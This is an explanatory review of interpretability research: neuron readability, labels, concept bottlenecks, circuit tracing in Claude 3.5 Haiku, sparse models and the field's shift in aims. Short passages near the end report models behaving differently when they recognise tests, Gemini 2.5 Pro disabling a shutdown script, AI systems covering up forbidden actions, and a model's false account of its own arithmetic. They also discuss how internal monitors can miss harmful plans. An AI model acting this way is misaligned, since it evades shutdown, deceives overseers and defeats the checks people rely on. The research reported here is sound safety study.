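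The team also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure understates the share of active neurons the model keeps. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that handles every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, the router seems to do some of the sorting that makes neurons look selective. When the team replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. The team hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

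None of this contradicts Cammarata's claim that people can describe what 90% of neurons do, which the team at inneratom-ai plans to test separately. The team's results bear on how much such descriptions explain when combined. If every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, an account of how the largest Gemma model predicts a single token would be 2.86 million words long, about five times the length of *War and Peace*.

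### Describing the parts and understanding the computation

Several researchers objected that Cammarata's essay misleads readers about how much people understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and complained that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

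Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose function a person can state, while Hilton estimates how much of a model's entire internal computation people understand. Hilton's figure is a rough guess, since there is no agreed unit for measuring that understanding.

Flipping the sign of one output weight in the two-neuron network that computes absolute values makes it return its input unchanged, but each neuron is still active on the same inputs. Someone could correctly describe which inputs activate each neuron in both networks and still not know which network computes absolute values.

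In this case, it would be enough to also describe what each neuron adds to the output, as Shone and Dunlap do. But in a large model, most neurons affect the output through later neurons, all of which read the same residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and 458,752 neurons write to it. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap, like the directions for the dog, the car and the boat.

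Linda Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that compression in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons even though the signals between them are mixed together. These results about MLP neurons also don't explain attention, which needs its own explanation.

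Cammarata accepts part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His more modest claim is that researchers can study a network directly, without first training another one to untangle it. Besides his own informal work, three teams have now provided good support for this, though one of them is at his company. If the claim holds, researchers could more easily start looking for an account of the whole computation.

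Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the teams that had tried the longest to fully understand the mechanisms of models, is now putting less effort into doing so. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that this used to be the team's main focus, but that over the past year it has shifted to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. He points to real cases of misbehaviour that need investigating, and to models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. He doesn't give tangled neurons as a reason for the shift.

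## Whether labels make a network easier to interpret

Labels tell engineers what a supervised network's outputs stand for, but not what the neurons in earlier layers compute. An image classifier has an output labeled "dog", but no annotator has marked one neuron as the detector for ears and another as the detector for fur. Training adjusts the neurons' weights in whatever way raises the score for the correct label, and the loss doesn't depend on whether such detectors exist.

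Two networks can give the same output for every labelled image even though one is much harder to interpret. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Network Dissection* by replacing the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of one another (mathematically, a rotation of the layer's activations). If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before. But the number of concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%.

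InceptionV1 learned from labels, but its last layer was almost unreadable, so labels don't guarantee readable neurons. They aren't required either, since most neurons in Qwen3-32B, which learned mostly from unlabelled text, seem to have one main job. Labels might still help on average, but only a comparison of networks trained in different ways can show whether they do.

### Counting concepts in one architecture

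Bau and colleagues made such a comparison in 2017. They used a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. In a network like AlexNet, each unit is applied at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. For each unit, the researchers selected the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the area people had marked for each concept:

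$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If a unit is active on 200 pixels and dogs cover 300, with 100 in common, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. The researchers calculated this score over the whole collection and counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, a lenient standard. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its units detected.

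They compared versions of AlexNet trained on labels with versions trained on ten self-supervised tasks, such as restoring the colours of a grey image or putting the pieces of an image back in order. A version trained on scene labels had the most detectors. The self-supervised versions had many detectors for textures but relatively few for objects. What they detected also depended on the task. The network that restored colours, for example, had seen only grey images and had almost no colour detectors. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), adds a different network trained to write captions, in which many object detectors emerged.

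These results support the intuition, but the comparison favoured the networks trained with labels. A unit counted as interpretable only if it matched a concept on the researchers' list, which covered objects and scenes and so suited networks trained to name them. The training data differed too, since some self-supervised tasks used video. The self-supervised methods of the time were also much weaker, and their features did far worse when researchers reused them for classification.

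Choices unrelated to labels also had large effects on the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while raising AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the number of units in the last of these layers increased the number of detectors, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Object outlines without labels

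*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a transformer on images without labels and did better than training with labels on a different measure. The transformer cuts each image into small square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text.

DINO uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives large and small crops of an image, and the teacher receives only large ones. Both turn their crops into probabilities over a set of unnamed categories, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. If both copies assigned the same probabilities to every image, their outputs would match without either having learned anything, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

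To see which parts of an image the network used, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that received 60% of the attention in the last layer and compared them with the true outlines of objects. They used the same overlap score as Bau and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

| Patch size | Random weights | Trained on labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

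By this measure, the labelled network was hardly better than one with random weights. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, points out that the supervised network had trained on the same data. The comparison therefore holds both the architecture and the images fixed, which few others do. Caron and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a class label reduces a whole picture to one item from a fixed list, so a network can often get the label right without separating the dog from the lawn.

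DINO's training differs in its reliance on large and small crops as well as in its lack of labels. More importantly, an attention map shows where the network takes information from, but not what it does with it. For example, a map that neatly outlines a dog doesn't explain how the network tells a husky from a wolf.

### What networks learn with and without labels

If labelled and unlabelled training led to completely different features, researchers would have to interpret each kind of network from scratch. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matching units in eight image models. The models' training signals included class labels, captions and images alone, and three of the models generated images. The researchers ran pairs of models on the same images and measured how closely each unit's activation map in one model matched each unit's map in the other. They kept a pair of units only if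 each was among the other's five closest matches.

They typically found around 50 shared concepts, including object parts, contours and colours. These account for a small share of the units in such models. But the models differed in architecture and sometimes in data, so a concept found in all of them probably doesn't depend on labels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since found shared neurons in language models from different families with up to 14 billion parameters, and across image generators and models trained on captions.

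Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features instead of matching units. They trained one sparse autoencoder on three models: a vision transformer (ViT) that had learned from ImageNet's labels, SigLIP, which had learned from images with text, and DinoV2, a successor of DINO. The autoencoder receives the activations of one model and has to rebuild those of all three from the same list of 6,144 features. For each feature, the team calculated how evenly its activity was spread across the models:

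$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity that comes from model $i$. A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features were at the peak near 1, and a second group scored around 0.6.

Features that are active equally often can still be active on different images. Only 33% of the labelled model's feature activity, 34% of SigLIP's and 27% of DinoV2's coincided with activity in both other models. Some features, such as those for converging perspective lines and tilted views, were active only in DinoV2.

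The method also favours shared features, because they help to reconstruct the activations of three models at once. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close match in the separate autoencoders. Their results are good evidence that models trained with and without labels learn some of the same features, but they don't show which model is easier for people to understand.

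### Asking people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by showing participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asking them which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on nine models. These included two pairs with the same architecture, where one model had learned from about a million ImageNet images and the other from 400 million captioned images. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time on all nine models, and neither the amount of data nor the training method made much difference.

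However, people could sometimes choose the right image in this test without seeing what strongly activates a unit, because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, when guessing would give 50%. After correcting for these above-chance scores, the ranking of the two models reversed.

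Colin and colleagues then designed a new test for six vision transformers. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed people examples of what activated each one. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. A clicking score of 50 is chance level.

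| Model | Learned from | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that labels help. Colin and colleagues instead attribute the result to large-scale, general-purpose pre-training rather than to either training signal, because models trained with captions and models trained on images alone both did worse than the model of the same size trained with labels. But none of the four lower-scoring models learned from class labels, so the lack of labels would explain the pattern equally well. Six models are too few to separate the two explanations, and Colin and colleagues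 acknowledge that differences in training data may also matter. The models trained with labels may also have had an advantage because the test images came from ImageNet, the usual training set for such classifiers.

Scores differ about as much within the labelled and unlabelled groups as between them. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both learned without labels, but DINOv3 scored 8.6 points higher, only 6.4 points behind the best model trained with labels. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages features that are active in small, well-defined parts of an image. Across the six models, this property had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. If this property makes features readable, engineers could train for it directly, with or without labels.

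People were also most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score. An explanation that feels clear may still be wrong, so researchers can't simply ask participants how well they understand a model.

### Labels for the steps in between

Since class labels leave the intermediate steps unnamed, an obvious remedy is to label those steps too. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) does this by splitting a network into two parts:

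$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For a knee X-ray $x$, the first part $g$ predicts concepts a doctor would recognise, such as whether there are bone spurs. The second part $f$ predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value, and $f$ then predicts the severity again using the correction. In the paper's experiments, these models made about as many errors on the final task as ordinary networks did.

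There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training teaches $f$ with the true concepts. Sequential training first trains $g$ and then teaches $f$ with the concepts that $g$ predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to lower a combined loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss}$$

Joint training can let information leak through the named concepts. Suppose severity also depends on cartilage loss, which nobody labelled. For patients with bone spurs, $g$ could output 0.99 if the cartilage is healthy and 0.91 if it is damaged. A doctor would read both values as "bone spurs present", but $f$ can use the difference to predict severity. The concept loss is 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.09 for 0.91, so this encoding adds about $0.08\lambda$ to the joint loss for each of these patients with damaged cartilage. Joint training favours the encoding if it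 lowers the average task loss by more than it raises the average weighted concept loss. The concept called "bone spurs" then partly represents cartilage, and a doctor who changes 0.91 to 1 removes information that $f$ was using.

Sequential training doesn't train $g$ to create such a code, but $f$ can still learn to use any extra information the predicted values happen to contain. Independent training avoids this because $f$ is trained only on the true concepts.

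In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. For example, a network might predict bone spurs from something that usually accompanies them.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. Standard training requires the concept to be predictable from the unit, but doesn't stop the unit from containing other information. The paper adds the reverse requirement, that the unit be predictable from its concept. In the X-ray example, the unit would then have to take roughly the same value whenever bone spurs are present, so training would penalise using both 0.99 and 0.91.

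Even when a bottleneck has no leaks, labels for the concepts make only the last step, $f$, readable. They don't explain how $g$, an ordinary neural network with unnamed neurons, gets from millions of pixels to "bone spurs".

Early concept bottleneck models were also expensive because they needed concept labels for every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on images and text have removed this requirement, and most newer bottlenecks use one such model, CLIP. Researchers can choose concepts by name without labelling each image, but they depend on CLIP to recognise those concepts correctly.

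Some researchers now want to build similar constraints into language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes every stage of training, from the data to the loss, so that people can split the model's output into contributions from separate concepts. Developers who do this train for interpretability directly instead of relying on labels to produce it.

### Does the breadth of the data matter more?

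Labelled datasets are usually narrower than unlabelled ones, so a difference that seems to come from the labels may come from the range of the data instead. For example, a model that predicts any text on the web has to store far more everyday facts, such as Lillicrap and Kording's example about balloons, than a photo classifier does.

*TinyStories* (2023) gives some support to this argument. Its small language models learned from synthetic stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old knows. They had no more labels than other language models, but the paper reports that they were much easier to interpret than larger ones. Their small size may also have helped, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the simple stories.

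Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of simple stories more varied than TinyStories, and found that models trained on it were easier to interpret than models trained on TinyStories. *Understanding RL Vision* studied a network that learned to play a video game with automatically generated levels, and proposed that such networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. A plausible reason is that a network can memorise accidental details of a few levels, but needs general features such as "enemy" or "obstacle" to cope with thousands.

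These findings are compatible if more varied data makes each feature more general and easier to name, but also increases the number of features that a full explanation has to cover. A model trained on the whole web could then have very readable neurons and still be much harder to explain than a model trained on children's stories. None of these studies measured both effects in the same models, so this is only a reasonable guess.

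For large language models, nobody can run the most direct test, because there are no labels for trillions of tokens of text. Researchers can instead vary the later stages of training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fine-tuned language models to have known quirks, then checked how easily interpretability methods could find them. With the quirk kept equally strong, the training objective and the data both strongly affected how easy it was to find. Quirks from synthetic data were consistently harder to find than quirks from existing text. The training signal can therefore affect how easy a model is to interpret, even when its behaviour is similar. But the experiment compared fine-tuning methods rather than labelled and unlabelled training, and a planted quirk is a very small part of what a language model computes.

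## How much has been explained, and how much needs to be

Anyone who wants to know how a language model reached an answer has to trace the steps inside it, whether the model learned from labels or from raw text. The most detailed attempt to do this with a commercial model is in two companion papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

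### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing works on one prompt at a time, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which more readable parts take over from the MLPs. These parts come from a network called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it takes what an MLP reads and has to predict what the MLP adds to the residual stream. A feature at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

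$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of weights, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. Because of this mismatch, the researchers correct the replacement for the prompt they are studying. They add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as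 the original on that prompt, but it may still compute it differently.

Next, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from features for naming a capital, 1.5 from features for Texas and 0.5 from errors. Its input is 4, and without the Texas features it would be 2.5.

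The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers manually group features with similar meanings.

The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they swapped the Texas features for California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes two steps, although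 it uses a shortcut at the same time.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

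The last-digit step works like a table of memorised sums, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

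Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the attribution graph for the sum showed the two parallel paths. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process. An explanation could lower the training loss by resembling what people write, whether or not it matched the computation.

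Another example shows how little the training objective reveals. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to predict one token at a time, but when it writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes plans the rhyme before starting the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features changed the last word of the poem only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

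Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The graphs show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. For one prompt that asked for an antonym, a crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where the model attended, so the method couldn't detect it.

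Some of the tests gave mixed results. When the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays, features for declining to answer are active by default. Other features suppress them for a famous name such as Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues made the model invent a sport for Batkin by boosting the features for familiar names. But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make it decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

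### What has improved since

Researchers have eased several of these limits. Ameisen and colleagues noted that ordinary neurons could replace transcoder features, and a later comparison by Arora and colleagues suggests that this loses nothing, at least for choosing verb forms. Using neurons would save the considerable cost of training a transcoder for every model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a case with a known answer, which Anthropic's team did not have for Claude.

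AI agents have also reduced the human work. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that agents were carrying out some investigations for them. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's publications, lists HeadVis, a tool from May 2026 that helps people study attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). The feed also lists an April 2026 study that found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes.

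A more radical approach skips the graph. For Activation Oracles, published in December 2025, researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. This could replace hours of work with a single question. But the answer is again text from a trained model, which can be fluent and wrong, as the account of carrying the 1 was. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the field's direction, objects that a description generated from activations may be made up, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to it.

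With these tools, researchers can probably now usefully study more than a quarter of prompts. But the tools mostly make it faster to answer one question about one model, and even many such answers together don't necessarily explain the whole computation.

### Models trained to be easier to explain

Engineers can train models that are easier to explain instead of trying to explain existing ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. If a neuron has 1,000 input weights and 99% of them are zero, only ten connections are left to explain.

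For each of several simple tasks, researchers removed as much of a sparse model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pre-training loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The small circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary, at least for these tasks.

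For a given size, a model with more weights set to zero is easier to explain but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest Olmo 3 model has roughly a thousand times as many. In December 2025, the DeepMind team saw no signs that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

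Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other. Text can then pass through some layers of the dense model and some of the sparse one, and the combination still predicts the next token well. If this worked at scale, engineers could keep the capable dense model and study the sparse one. But the sparse model would be another replacement model, and researchers would have to check that it computes its answers in the same way as the dense model.

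With so few connections, researchers can try to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this on Gao and colleagues' model for computer code, on a sparse and a dense model trained on SimpleStories, and on Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

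### One network, several valid explanations

An explanation that passes its tests may still not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. There are different ways to build this from simpler operations, for example:

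- ($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)
- ($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by swapping activations between two runs. Suppose someone thinks that certain neurons store the value of "$a$ and $b$" from the first formula. With inputs 1 and 0, this value is 0 and the network outputs 1. With inputs 1 and 1, the value is 1. If the explanation is right, copying those neurons' activations from the second run into the first will change the output to 0. The explanation's score is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted.

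Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the same network, and both got perfect scores, each at several places in it. They then worked in the opposite direction, first searching for parts of the network that could compute "exclusive or" by themselves and then asking what the neurons in those parts represented. Many parts reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and even a single part had several consistent interpretations.

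Explanatory pluralism allows for different explanations only when their purpose or level differs. Méloux and colleagues kept both the same and still found explanations that contradicted each other, so pluralism doesn't remove this problem.

Méloux and colleagues studied networks with only six hidden neurons and a single task. A network that has to do many things may allow fewer alternative explanations, or its extra parts may allow more. Nobody can settle this by checking every candidate explanation in a large model. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations, as long as each helps people predict or control the network, or setting stricter standards for what counts as an explanation. A third option is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

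### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance. If 1,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

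*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, which had never been trained. They looked for activity that matched whether each sentence was positive or negative, and found some. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance.

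This happens because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. The word "terrible" still leads to different activations from "wonderful", and the classifier can learn which is which. Only the classifier, not BERT, has then learned something about film reviews.

A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the chance matches, but not effects that are clearly larger than chance yet no larger than in a random network. Earlier studies that the paper cites found readable-looking sparse autoencoder features in untrained transformers, and some intervention-based methods also produced explanations for random networks.

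The simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a classifier finds the sentiment of a review with 80% accuracy in the trained model and 72% in the random copy, only 8 points reflect what the model learned. In the paper's tests, this comparison removed some false findings and made many others look much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network, or use a version from partway through training, to narrow down where a finding comes from. Neuroscientists can't use this control because they can't build a second brain with the same anatomy but random connections.

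The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain their findings are, and state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. When several explanations fit because they have been tested on too little data, it recommends allowing only simpler ones. When the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions. Networks often contain such backup mechanisms. If researchers remove one and another takes over, the first can look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

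The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is clearly not an artifact of the method. An untrained network couldn't name the capital of Texas, let alone switch to Sacramento when someone changed Texas to California. But the result doesn't rule out other valid descriptions of the same computation, and Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Two laboratories change their aims

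Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They were disappointed by their own progress and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, backup mechanisms made their experiments hard to interpret, and most techniques worked poorly on models that use tools and write long chains of reasoning. They suspect that networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on understanding these rules.

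The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Their main example comes from Anthropic, where tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly found no misbehaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a vector that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

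Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Lindsey gives different reasons for Anthropic's change of priorities, which he announced on 3 December 2026. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If people can learn less from what models write, they need ways to monitor what happens inside the models. He also mentions that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone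 has to find out why the systems did this and explain it to the public.

Nanda and Lindsey both know the technical obstacles well, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). But only DeepMind's reasons help much in judging whether a full account is feasible. Anthropic's reasons are mainly about urgency, and a team may put off a goal it still considers possible.

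### Is partial understanding enough?

People often use technology before they understand it. Steam engines ran for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits their efficiency, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. He also called working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance".

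Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so calling engineers' lack of understanding of AI models "unprecedented" sounds like an exaggeration. But aspirin works the same way in a clinical trial as it does at home, so doctors can learn a lot from a good trial without knowing the mechanism. Tests of an AI model may be less informative, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test. Developers also replace their models far more often than chemists replace aspirin, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

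In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said that catching 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time would help a lot if other methods filled the gaps. This case for partial understanding doesn't depend on the comparison with older technologies. He also said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

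How much protection Nanda's 90% would give depends on how the misses are distributed. Taken literally, the figure means an 81% chance of catching a particular concept on a particular occasion. If a model plans something harmful on five occasions, a monitor whose misses are independent overlooks all five only about once in 4,000 cases, but a monitor with no feature for that kind of plan overlooks all five every time. Someone who knows only the average can't tell which case applies.

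The Sonnet 4.5 case has a similar weakness, which Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge. The vector for recognising tests might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the vector represents.

How much of a model people need to understand depends on what they want to claim. To explain why a model covered up an action last week, an investigator may need to find and test only one path through the network. To claim that the model will never do so in a situation nobody has tested, the investigator also has to account for parts that were inactive in every test. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, but so far they exist only for very small models.

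Defenders of the ambitious goal think it is too early to give up. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing simpler and more faithful circuits as signs of progress. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its benefits within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on a practical task, work that scores well will survive even if it explains nothing.

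Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important problems in AI safety, thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

The argument from Newton and Darwin is a persuasive reason for some people to keep trying, but it would support almost any basic research and doesn't show that this programme will succeed. Nanda and his colleagues accept that they have given up on complete reverse-engineering "in a strictly technical sense", but they still want it to continue as one bet among several. The effort has never been very large, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research in 2025, put the number of people working on it full time at between 100 and 200.
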